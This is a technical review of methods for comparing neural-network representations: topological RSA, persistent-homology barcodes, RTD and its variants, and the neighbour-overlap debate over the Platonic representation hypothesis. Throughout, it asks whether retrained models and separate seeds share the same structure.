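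A difference is easier to detect when the task is harder. Lin and Kriegeskorte made the task harder by adding random Gaussian errors to the distances to imitate noisy recordings. Once the noise level reached 0.2, the geometry-sensitive settings outperformed the others, and the best thresholds moved towards ordinary RSA as the noise grew.

If compression protected against noise, one would expect the opposite. A likely explanation is that a nearly binary table records only which side of a cutoff each distance falls on. Close to the cutoff, a small error can flip an entry from 0 to 1, and further away a real difference between two layers leaves no trace. The full ordering keeps many weak clues, which can add up over 1,891 distances. Lin's (2024) thesis on the method describes comparisons based on the transformed tables as robust to noise and individual idiosyncrasies. The layer experiment supports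 this only in that moderate compression did no damage when there was little noise.

For the shortest-path tables, accuracy fell sharply as *l* rose and hardly depended on *u*. Both results make sense given how the tables work. Raising *l* creates more connections of length zero, and chains of them merge inputs that weren't very close, as P merged Q and R. Lowering *u* removes the longer connections, but a series of shorter ones can usually link the same inputs.

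One result looks more favourable to topology. Lin and Kriegeskorte drew maps on which each point is a layer of one run and layers with similar tables lie close together. The layers are better separated and progress more smoothly from early to late on the maps based on RGTMs and RGDMs than on the map based on RDMs, where several bunch up. But the topological maps use the thresholds that had scored best at identifying layers, and the RDM has no thresholds to tune, so tuning may partly explain the difference.

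### The same test on brain scans

The method came from neuroscience, and Lin and Kriegeskorte also tested it on existing fMRI scans, with 24 people in place of the ten runs and eight visual regions in place of the layers. The best thresholds for recognising a region in a held-out person were *l* = 0.40 and *u* = 0.65, which leave only the middle quarter of the distances graded and flatten the rest, although many other settings did nearly as well. The topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive zones again did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.434), and local extractors did worse than both.

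In the version of the paper published in October 2024, Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that tRSA only matched ordinary RSA in both experiments. They write that the results don't support replacing geometric tables with topological ones in general, and that RSA may not need topology to suppress irrelevant variation. They stress instead that topological tables achieved the same accuracy with far less information.

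They also suggest using tRSA to test theories that predict the shape of a representation but not its exact distances. For example, a theory might hold that the responses of neurons that track which way an animal is facing form a ring. Many different RDMs are compatible with a ring, so ordinary RSA has no single RDM to test, but an RGTM can express the prediction directly. This use doesn't depend on how well tRSA recognises layers, but it requires a definite hypothesis about shape, and the paper offers none for visual representations in brains or image classifiers.

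### The open review and the choice of thresholds

A public review of the preprint, *Open review of Lin & Kriegeskorte* (2023), anticipated much of this. The reviewer found the figure-of-eight persuasive but thought that neither the brain scans nor the networks made a compelling case for topology. They suggested that the vision data may lack the kind of structure these tables capture, and that a simpler system, such as the head-direction circuit, would show the benefits better. The reviewer also noted that the noise results contradicted the expectation set out in the introduction.

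The published version largely concedes these points. It says the representations in both experiments have many dimensions and no simple predicted topology, and it suggests head direction and simple visual patterns as better tests for future work. It also says the experiments provided no evidence that topology reduces noise more than signal, although the introduction still gives noise reduction as a reason for the lower threshold.

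The reviewer's other main worry was that researchers could keep adjusting the method's two thresholds until the result looked good. If a researcher tries 20 independent settings, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

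Lin and Kriegeskorte respond with several safeguards in the published version. Researchers can fix the thresholds in advance, from theory or from an earlier study of different data. They can test a small number of settings and correct for the number of tests, or choose the thresholds in an independent analysis, such as a layer-identification test. In each case, they should report the whole search. If a theory directly predicts an RGTM, they don't need to choose thresholds and can compute the rank correlation between the predicted RGTM and the measured RDM.

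This advice seems adequate if people follow it. The cleanest way to compare networks across seeds would be to choose *l* and *u* on one group of runs and apply them unchanged to a separate group. The reviewer also could not find the method in the documentation of rsatoolbox, the Python toolbox that was supposed to include it. The documentation now lists functions for both the threshold and shortest-path transforms under *Operations on RDMs*.

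*The topology of representational geometry* (2025) argues that tRSA, like RSA, computes no true topological descriptor, since it never identifies the loops themselves. The paper illustrates the problem with RSA using a torus, the surface of a hollow doughnut, which has two independent loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube. Flattening the torus onto a plane leaves a ring with only one loop. For 1,000 points sampled from a torus, the rank correlation between the RDMs before and after flattening was 0.986, so RSA would treat the two shapes as nearly the same. The criticism of tRSA is fair as a description of the method. An RGDM can change a great deal when a loop appears, as in the figure of eight, but someone still has to work out from the table that a loop is the reason.

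### What recognising a layer leaves untested

The layer test is useful for comparing methods because the right answer is known, but quite different methods can pass it. In five ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different starting weights, Cui and colleagues found that every layer's best match in another run was the corresponding layer, under both CKA and their corrected version of it. Yet the two scores had led to opposite conclusions in the comparison of noisy copies with a fine-tuned network. Passing the layer test therefore doesn't show which score better measures what two representations share.

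The test also doesn't show whether two runs share any particular concept. Recognising a layer depends on what distinguishes one depth from another, and a concept that affected every layer's table in the same way wouldn't help with that. A run that lacked such a concept could still have all its layers recognised, because its tables would be further from all the averages by about the same amount.

The choice of inputs also limits the test. A concept can affect the distances only if the inputs differ in it, and nobody chose the 62 images to test a safety-relevant concept. CIFAR-10 has no category for faces or places, so many of the images matched none of the labels used in training.

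Lin and Kriegeskorte warn that topological tables can depend on the choice of inputs even more than geometric ones do. In the worked example, removing P from the list changed the distance between Q and R, which could not happen with an ordinary Euclidean distance. Quantile thresholds add to the problem because most of the new distances will be large if a batch of unrelated inputs is added, so the old pairs will move down the ranking and some may fall below *l*.

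A well-sampled set of inputs can also make the topology uninformative. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of striped patterns at evenly spaced orientations covering the full cycle, which many different visual codes would arrange in a circle. A comparison based only on the circle would miss that some of these codes represent vertical and horizontal stripes more precisely than slanted ones.

Suppose the researcher with the monitor tries to design better inputs by writing 50 pairs of similarly worded requests, with one harmful and one harmless request in each pair. The 100 requests have 4,950 distances between them, only 50 of which are within a pair. Those 50 may well be among the smallest because the wording is so similar. With *l* = 0.40, the transform would set the smallest 1,980 distances to zero, probably including all 50. The harmful-request direction would then be detectable only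 through the distances between unrelated requests. Ordinary RSA would keep the 50 distances, but they would make up just 1% of the table. A high score from either method would therefore be poor evidence that the direction had recurred.

Depth may not be the right standard for judging similarity measures. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) instead scores each measure by how well it tracks measured functional differences between networks, such as how accurately a probe can read information from a layer. Although CKA is very good at matching layers across seeds, it did poorly on the parts of this benchmark that varied layer depth or deleted principal components. Some measures could predict differences in how networks performed on unfamiliar data, but on one challenge set none did significantly better than chance. The benchmark predates tRSA. Its results for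 CKA suggest that a method's ability to recognise a layer in a new run is a poor guide to whether it will detect that the layer has lost a capability.

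## Persistent-homology scores for comparing networks

Topological RSA preserves neighbour relations but does not identify clusters or loops. Persistent homology identifies both, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance because it considers all of them. Researchers can use it to compare two layers by overall shape alone, or to also track which input is which. The choice matters because two layers can have exactly the same shape with the inputs in different places.

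### From points to a barcode

For example, in run A, the activation vectors of the four requests from the first section are the corners of a rectangle with sides of 5 and 12 and diagonals of 13. The harmful requests (kill a person, steal a car) are at the two ends of one short side, and the harmless ones (kill a process, steal the show) are at the two ends of the other.

Two points are connected when the distance between them is at most some threshold, which grows from zero. At first, each point is its own cluster. At 5 the short sides appear, leaving one harmful cluster and one harmless cluster. At 12 the long sides appear. Either one would be enough to merge the two clusters, and together they also create a loop around the empty middle. At 13 the diagonals appear. By convention, three points that are all connected to each other form a filled triangle, so the middle fills in and the loop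 disappears.

The barcode records when each of these features appears and disappears:

| Feature | Appears at | Disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 0 | 5 |
| Cluster | 0 | 5 |
| Cluster | 0 | 12 |
| Cluster | 0 | Never |
| Loop | 12 | 13 |

With more points, a computer counts the loops by linear algebra. A map ∂₁ sends each connection to its two endpoints, and a map ∂₂ sends each filled triangle to its three sides, with all arithmetic done modulo 2. The number of loops is

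dim ker ∂₁ − dim im ∂₂,

or the number of independent closed paths minus the number that filled triangles account for. At a threshold of 12, run A has one closed path and no triangles, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. At 13 it has three independent closed paths, and the triangles account for all of them.

Analysts usually treat long bars as real structure and short ones as noise. By that standard, run A has two clear clusters and a loop that hardly counts as real structure.

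### Identical barcodes with different inputs in the clusters

Another run, E, uses the same four corners but swaps "steal a car" with "kill a process", so the short sides join the two "kill" requests and the two "steal" requests. Its barcode is identical to run A's, but its clusters group the requests by verb, while run A's group them by harm.

Ordinary RSA detects the difference, since the correlation between the two runs' distances is −0.29. Comparing barcodes can't reveal it, because a barcode doesn't record which inputs formed each cluster or loop. Matching barcodes are therefore no evidence that two runs share a concept. A mismatch is more informative, because a barcode depends only on the distances, so two runs with different barcodes must have different RDMs.

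*Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism of an earlier method that compares standard barcodes. The paper's score, RTD, uses the fact that both networks received the same inputs.

### How RTD keeps track of the inputs

RTD starts from the two runs' distance tables, *w* and *w̃*. It divides each by its own 0.9 quantile so that larger activations alone don't make a run look different. It then builds a combined table, min(*w*, *w̃*), which holds the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs. As the threshold grows, two inputs become connected in the combined graph once their distance in *either* run is within the threshold.

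If run A already groups the inputs the way run E does, adding run E's connections changes little. Otherwise, the combined graph merges clusters that are still separate in run A, or contains loops that run A lacks. RTD represents each discrepancy as a bar that starts when the discrepancy appears and ends when it disappears. The score is the total length of the bars, averaged over both directions (A against E and E against A). Barannikov and colleagues suggest averaging the score over ten random batches of 500 inputs.

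For runs A and E, all four sides of the rectangle have length 5 in the combined table, so the combined graph links all four requests at 5. Run A doesn't merge its two clusters until 12, which gives a bar of length 7. The combined graph also contains a loop from 5 onwards that run A lacks until 12, which gives a second bar of length 7. The total is 14, or about 1.08 after dividing by the quantile (13 here). Runs B and C, the swapped and rotated copies of run A, have the same distances as A, so they would score 0 against it.

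The full calculation is slow, so Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, propose a shortcut that ignores loops. It uses the minimum spanning tree (MST), the set of connections that links all the inputs with the least total length. Clusters merge at exactly the lengths of the tree's connections, so the total length of the cluster bars is

RTD-lite(*w*, *w̃*) = MST(*w*) − MST(min(*w*, *w̃*)),

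where MST stands for the tree's total length. In the example this is (5 + 5 + 12) − (5 + 5 + 5) = 7 before rescaling, which counts the late merger and leaves out the loop. The time needed grows with the square of the number of inputs.

RTD-lite doesn't always agree with the full RTD score. Both teams split a cloud of 300 random points into between 2 and 12 clusters, placed the clusters on a circle of radius 10, and compared each arrangement with the original cloud. RTD rose steadily with the number of clusters while RTD-lite fell steadily, so the arrangement furthest from the original by one score was the closest by the other. Tulchinskii and colleagues explain that many clusters on a circle start to resemble a single cluster again. This is plausible because two clusters on opposite sides have centres 20 apart, while neighbours among twelve evenly spaced clusters are only about 5 apart.

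### What RTD found in separately trained networks

Barannikov and colleagues report only one comparison of networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. They compared four such ResNet-20 image classifiers with a "fast geometric ensemble", which collects its four networks during a single training run and is known to be less diverse. They also measured disagreement, the share of images on which two networks predict different classes, divided by their mean error rate.

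The average RTD between networks was 15.27 for the separately trained group and 10.45 for the fast ensemble, a difference of 32%. Disagreement differed by 34% and 1 − CKA by 65%, and both were also lower for the fast ensemble. The similar percentages for RTD and disagreement are encouraging, but two groups are weak evidence of a relationship.

The paper's best-known result is a much higher correlation between RTD and disagreement, 0.976 for one architecture and 0.971 for another, compared with 0.818 and 0.924 for 1 − CKA. These correlations come from comparing a network after each pass through the training data with the *same* network at the end of training. RTD and disagreement both shrink as the network approaches its final state, so a high correlation is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that RTD can be used to identify which of two retrained networks behaves more like the original.

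Barannikov and colleagues also distorted the input images in eight ways, such as blurring and rotation, and tracked how a network's representations changed as the distortion got stronger. RTD followed disagreement more closely than CKA did for all eight distortions, but CKA followed the error rate more closely for seven. Which score looks better depends on whether one wants to predict disagreement or the error rate.

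### RTD in the ReSi benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) ran the missing test across seeds. Their benchmark applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (collections of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). For one of its six tests, they trained networks that differed only in their seeds and measured how much each pair's predicted probabilities differed. A good measure should give the lowest similarity scores to the pairs whose predictions differ most.

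The table gives rank correlations for one example network in each domain, and higher is better. "Neighbour overlap" is the number of inputs that appear among an input's ten nearest neighbours in both networks, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| Measure | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) | Images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | −0.14 | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
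| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Only the text result for RTD is statistically significant. It is also the most relevant here, because the BERT networks differed in their pretraining seeds, not only their fine-tuning seeds. Still, 0.33 is far below 0.97. The harder task probably explains part of the drop, since retrained networks tend to differ from each other by similar amounts, which leaves little variation to predict. But the other measures did better on the same task in all three examples.

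Another ReSi test checks whether a measure can tell apart networks that rely on different features. Klabunde and colleagues added a shortcut to the training data, such as a coloured dot that gives away an image's category, and varied how reliable it was. Networks trained with equally reliable shortcuts should resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. RTD separated the groups perfectly in the image and graph examples, with a score of 1.00. For BERT it scored 0.39, compared with about 0.29 for random guessing with three groups of five networks. CKA scored 0.38 and RSA 0.47, and the best measures, all based on neighbours, reached 0.64. Most whole-layer scores were therefore poor at detecting that these language models relied on a different cue.

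Across the whole benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues found that topology-based measures generally did worse than measures based on alignment, similarity matrices or neighbours. They tested only two topology-based measures, RTD and a score called IMD, which doesn't use the correspondence between inputs. The benchmark didn't include tRSA. CKA did best for text and neighbour overlap did best overall for images, so RTD's weak results don't count against the broader idea that neighbour relations are what networks share.

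### The refinements of June 2026

RTD scores are awkward to interpret for two reasons. The two directions can give very different values, which averaging hides, and the scores have no upper limit. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) proposes a remedy for each problem.

Imagine that run F maps every input to a single point. The combined table for A and F is then all zeros. Measured from run A, every cluster that A keeps separate counts as a discrepancy. Measured from run F, the combined table is identical to F's own, so the score is 0. Wang and Hu's symmetric version, SRTD, instead compares the combined graph with a stricter one, which connects two inputs only when they are close in *both* runs. In its spanning-tree form,

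SRTD-lite = MST(max(*w*, *w̃*)) − MST(min(*w*, *w̃*)).

For runs A and E this gives 36 − 15 = 21 before rescaling, whichever run comes first.

To put scores on a fixed scale, they propose normalized topological similarity (NTS), the rank correlation between two runs' distances for the pairs of inputs linked in at least one run's spanning tree. A variant uses the thresholds at which the pairs join the same cluster instead of distances. Runs A and E score −1 under both versions because the pairs that join first in one run join last in the other. Runs A and D score 1 because stretching the long distances doesn't change the order.

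Wang and Hu tested the scores on ten small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, averaging over all 45 pairs. With CKA, RSA and NTS, a layer was most similar to layers at nearby depths in the other run, and similarity declined smoothly with distance. The RTD family gave irregular results. For example, the first layer could be closer to the eighth than the fourth layer was. They attribute this to the lack of a fixed scale and to the rough correction by the 0.9 quantile. This irregularity is a serious problem for using RTD to find corresponding layers across seeds.

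They also warn that a few very long bars can dominate the total, as a single bar did in one comparison of language models. Their other examples are less extreme. Between a Qwen mathematics model and a DeepSeek model distilled from it, for example, the three longest bars added up to 1.76 out of a total length of about 80.

Each of those three bars can also be traced to particular inputs. One involved two questions about whom a person may not marry, in Canada and in the UK, both answered "Parents or grandparents". Another involved two unrelated questions, both answered "I have no comment". A safety researcher could run the same analysis on harmful and harmless requests to see which ones two training runs group differently. That would be more useful than a single score for the layer, although a bar only identifies inputs, and finding the direction that separates them would take further work.

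NTS results depend on preprocessing and the choice of layer. Scores for language models were surprisingly low unless Wang and Hu first standardised each activation dimension, and they chose the sixth layer for their main comparison because it distinguished the models best. That comparison covered different published models, not different training seeds.

### A burst of change during alignment fine-tuning

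Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, applied plain barcodes to a question closer to safety. They fine-tuned four language models on replies that people had preferred, with data chosen to make them helpful, harmless or a mixture of the two. TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B were pretrained base models, while Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them.

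At each checkpoint, they recorded the activation vector at the last token of each of 250 prompts and computed barcodes from random subsets of 160. They measured change by the Wasserstein distance between the loop bars at successive checkpoints. To compute this distance, the bars of the two barcodes are paired so that their endpoints have to move as little as possible overall, and that movement is the distance.

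The change was concentrated early in training, peaking after 15 to 20 steps in Gemma and after 5 to 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. To check that this wasn't an accident of the measure, Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the checkpoints. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, significantly more of the change fell in the first third with the true order than with the shuffled orders.

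They then repeated the early part of training with three seeds for every model except Phi-3, varying both the initial LoRA weights and the order of the data. The burst rose, peaked and decayed along nearly the same curve each time. Its timing therefore seems reproducible when a given base model is fine-tuned with this recipe. Like other comparisons of fine-tuning seeds, though, this experiment does not show what would happen if pretraining were repeated.

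It also doesn't identify a feature, mainly because the burst looked the same whatever the models were learning. Each model had nine trajectories, three for each kind of training data. These can be divided into three groups of three in 1,680 ways, and Malhotra and colleagues checked whether the true grouping separated the trajectories more than the alternatives did. It didn't (*p* = 0.998 for TinyLlama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.93 for Mistral). If the burst reflected the formation of a direction for harmful requests, one would expect training on harmless replies to produce a different burst from training on helpful ones. A simpler possibility is that the models were adjusting to something all the data had in common, such as the format of a conversation with an assistant.

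Much cruder measures also detected the burst, including the movement of the points' centre and the average distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is sensitive to scale, so an overall expansion of the activations would be enough to change it. If every distance in run A doubled, its loop bar would move from 12–13 to 24–26, even though each request would have the same neighbours.

The loop bars kept changing after the cruder measures had settled, and Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects something the cruder measures miss. They may be right, but it is hard to say what that something is. They found that a purely random cloud with the same number of points and dimensions produces about 238 loops, so many of the loops in the real data may not mean anything either. Plain barcodes also don't record which prompts form a loop, so nobody can trace a change in the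 barcodes to harmful requests in particular. RTD could have kept track of the prompts, because they were the same at every checkpoint.

By the end of training, the barcodes differed between the three kinds of data, and harmless data generally changed them most. But the repeated seeds covered only the early burst, so this later difference rests on one run for each kind of data. Chen and colleagues' reruns showed that much of such a difference can come from the seed.

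The models' refusal rates are another reason for caution. The three base models refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, so their barcodes couldn't be matched to any change in refusals. Phi-3's refusal rate did rise, to between 8% and 40% depending on the training data, but Phi-3 is the only model that Malhotra and colleagues didn't retrain with other seeds.

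## The dispute over whether neighbours or distances converge

Topological comparison assumes that networks agree more about which inputs are neighbours than about exact distances. Researchers have argued over this since *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, two networks should grow more alike even if one learns from images and the other from text.

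Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from comparing different models, often a vision model with a language model, rather than seeds of one training recipe. Such models differ in architecture, data and objective, so weak agreement between them doesn't mean two seeds disagree. The dispute still matters for retraining because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the score and how researchers apply it. One of the papers also studies repeated runs directly.

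### Counting shared neighbours

The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Vision models received the images and language models received the captions. For each pair of models, the score was the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap,

overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*,

where *n* is the number of inputs and *N*_A(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in model A. It is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. The ReSi benchmark used a variant that divides by the number of inputs on either list.

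Runs A and E from the previous section show how much the overlap depends on *k*. Both place four requests at the corners of the same rectangle, but A groups them by harm and E groups them by verb. With *k* = 1, the neighbour of "kill a person" is "steal a car" in run A and "kill a process" in run E. The other three requests also change neighbours, so the overlap is 0. With *k* = 2, each request's neighbours are all the others except the one diagonally opposite. That one is the same in both runs, so the overlap is 1. The overlap expected between unrelated models also rises with *k*. It is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 1/3 for *k* = 1 and 2/3 for *k* = 2.

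For the Wikipedia pairs, with *k* = 10, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. The overlap was higher for more capable language models but reached only 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

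Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that a wide layer, with many units relative to the number of inputs, can have a CKA well above zero with an unrelated layer. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours, *k*, and the number of inputs, *n*.

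The other reason is that models have many layers, and researchers seldom know which layers of two different models correspond. They therefore compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 such pairs, and each is another chance to get a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image goes with a random caption, and recompute the score. They repeat this many times and take as a threshold *c* the score that shuffled inputs exceed about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

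*s*_cal = max((*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), 0).

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 gives a calibrated score of 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. A larger model with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.375 also has a calibrated score of 0.20, so its apparent advantage disappears. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the researchers recompute that maximum after every shuffle so that the threshold accounts for the search over layers.

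They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, while neighbour overlap's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the paired models seemed to place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances.

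Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models with identical distances must also have identical neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Shuffling removes only the agreement that unrelated inputs would produce. Two untrained networks can still score above the threshold, so a positive calibrated score doesn't show that two networks *learned* the same thing.

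### Shared connections across the whole set

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local while CKA is global, and only CKA depends on the size of distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences by adding a global score that does not depend on the size of distances.

Their score compares the two models' minimum spanning trees, which RTD-lite also uses. A tree on *n* inputs has *n* − 1 connections, so the spanning-tree overlap is

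tree overlap = |*T*_A ∩ *T*_B| / (*n* − 1),

where *T*_A and *T*_B are the connections in the two trees.

Suppose a run places six requests along a line, with two about weapons at 0 and 1, two about fraud at 10 and 12, and two about recipes at 30 and 33. The tree's five connections are one within each pair, one from weapons to fraud and one from fraud to recipes. A second run puts weapons at 0 and 1, recipes at 10 and 13, and fraud at 30 and 32. The three connections within pairs are the same, but the two longer ones differ, so the tree overlap is 3/5 = 0.6.

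You et al. used the same sort of vision and language models as Gröger's team, also in 204 pairs. After calibration, every pair scored above chance on both neighbour overlap and tree overlap, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They conclude that relations between inputs converge globally as well as locally.

To bring distances back in, they gave each shared connection a weight between 0 and 1:

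*w* = exp(−|log(*a*/*b*)| / *τ*).

Here *a* and *b* are the connection's lengths in the two models, with each model's distances divided by their 90th percentile. A smaller *τ* requires closer agreement. The table gives the weight for a connection that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, followed by the average share of each score that remained in the experiment.

| *τ* | Weight for a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap left | Tree overlap left |
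|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall in the scores is expected because a stricter *τ* gives any mismatch less weight. Mismatches of 10% to 20% would produce roughly the scores in the first two rows, so the models' distances for shared neighbours aren't wildly different. The smaller rise in scores with model size as *τ* became stricter is more informative, and it appeared for both neighbours and trees. You et al. found the same pattern with cosine similarity, with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data, and in comparisons of video with text.

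### Which kinds of agreement imply others

Shi and colleagues argue that these papers reach different conclusions partly because their criteria differ in strength. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. When agreement is exact and no two distances within a model are equal, most of the criteria can be ranked in a single order. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

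| What the two models must agree on | Score that depends on it |
|---|---|
| All distances | None of those above |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | Linear CKA |
| All distances, apart from scale and a constant shift | Ordinary correlation of two RDMs |
| The order of all distances | Rank correlation of two RDMs |
| Each input's ranking of the other inputs | None of those above |
| Each input's *k* nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |

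The order of all distances determines both the spanning tree and the neighbour sets, but neither of these determines the other. The Platonic hypothesis, in its idealised form, concerns distances, while its main evidence comes from comparing neighbour sets.

Runs A and D from the first section illustrate the gap, because their distances differ in size but not in order. They agree on every row from the fourth down. Their CKA is 0.99, only slightly below its maximum of 1, but Shi and colleagues show that CKA can come close to zero even when two representations agree on the order of every distance.

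A CKA of exactly 1 would guarantee complete neighbour overlap, but real scores are never perfect, and a high CKA doesn't guarantee a high overlap. A tiny difference in distances can swap an input's tenth and eleventh neighbours, so two networks can pass a loose test of distances and fail a strict test of neighbours.

Vision and language models disagree about the order of distances as well as their sizes, so the earlier results can't be explained the way the example of run D suggests, by a stretch that preserves the order. Shi and colleagues tested that explanation by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's. After allowing for scale and a constant shift, the best order-preserving stretch explained at most about a tenth of a percent more of the discrepancy in the typical pair. About 10% to 12% remained unexplained by any of their fits.

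The evidence for global convergence from spanning trees is also weaker than it looks, because every minimum spanning tree connects each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree connected an input only to more distant inputs, replacing one of those connections with a connection to its nearest neighbour would reduce the tree's total length.

In the six-request example, all three shared connections are nearest-neighbour connections. The tree overlap is 0.6 even though the two runs arrange the three topics differently. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared connections among pretrained vision and language models were also nearest-neighbour connections.

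A random selection of connections from the tree would give a figure nearly as high, because about 85% of each tree's connections join nearest neighbours. The remaining connections, which bridge groups of neighbours, are more informative. The typical pair of models shared 1.6% of these in the middle layers and 3.5% in the last layer, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The models therefore share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grows with model size.

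### How the choice of layer affects calibration

The Aristotelian hypothesis depends on CKA losing its upward trend after calibration. Shi and colleagues trace much of this loss to the practice of calibrating a maximum over layers. For randomly matched inputs, the expected CKA between two layers is

√(*d*_A *d*_B) / (*n* − 1),

where *d*_A and *d*_B are the layers' effective dimensions, a measure of how many directions their activations vary along. The threshold for a maximum follows the pair of layers with the *highest* chance level. The highest actual score may come from a different pair.

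This happened with the BLOOMZ language models. For all but one size, the highest chance level came from one of the first two layers, while most of the best matches with vision models came from the last tenth of the network. From the smallest model to the largest, the average best score rose from 0.336 to 0.384, and the average threshold rose by almost the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184.

Shi and colleagues compared four families of language models with 17 vision models. The table gives the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models. A value of 1 means CKA always rose with size.

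| Family | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

For LLaMA-1, calibrating the maximum turned a rising trend into a falling one, but the trend stayed strongly positive at fixed layers. This is good evidence that the procedure can remove or reverse a trend, but weaker evidence about the models themselves, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each had only three sizes. Three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six.

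Shi had predicted that calibration would weaken the trend for Pythia by at least 0.10, but the trend weakened by only 0.034, because the raw score rose much faster than the threshold. Shi had also expected that calibrating each pair of layers *before* taking the maximum would preserve LLaMA-1's upward trend. The trend still reversed, to −0.88, so changing the order of these steps doesn't reliably solve the problem.

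Gröger's and Shi's results also still conflict. Gröger's team found that the trend vanished when they used a corrected version of CKA whose chance level is zero, with the correlation between CKA and capability falling from 0.65 to −0.01. In Shi's comparison, the correction barely changed the correlation, from 0.37 to 0.36, and the paper doesn't explain why its result differs.

Even the trend for neighbours can depend on whether extreme activations are clipped. The original protocol clips them before scaling each activation vector to unit length. When Shi and colleagues omitted the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers changed from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. They seem right to conclude that global convergence remains an open question, since the calibrated scores show that raw CKA was poor evidence for it but don't show that distances fail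 to converge.

### Larger evaluation sets

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised another objection, that 1,024 images are too few to test fine distinctions. If the collection contains only one other car, both models may pick it as a car's neighbour because nothing closer is available. With a million images, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

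Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images as queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when *k* was set to 1% of the collection's size. With a million candidates, more capable language models no longer had higher overlap at *k* = 10, though they still did at *k* = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

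Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so overlap doesn't have to collapse as a collection grows.

Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection changes what the score measures. The ten nearest of 15 million images are much closer to the query than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the test concerns finer differences. This clarification is useful but does little to rebut Koepke's team, which draws its conclusion from that same change of scale. Both accounts predict the collapse if two models agree at a coarse scale and disagree at a fine one.

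Shi's own version of the experiment includes a comparison across seeds, which the other papers lack. Shi measured the overlap at *k* = 10 while increasing the number of captioned images from 256 to 16,384. Besides vision and language models, the experiment included four pairs of Pythia-410M runs that differed in their pretraining seeds. For vision–language pairs, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, a drop of about 91%. The fitted slopes correspond to a drop of about 58% for pairs of vision models and only about 4% for the seed pairs. All 36 possible pairs of the nine seeds gave a similarly flat result.

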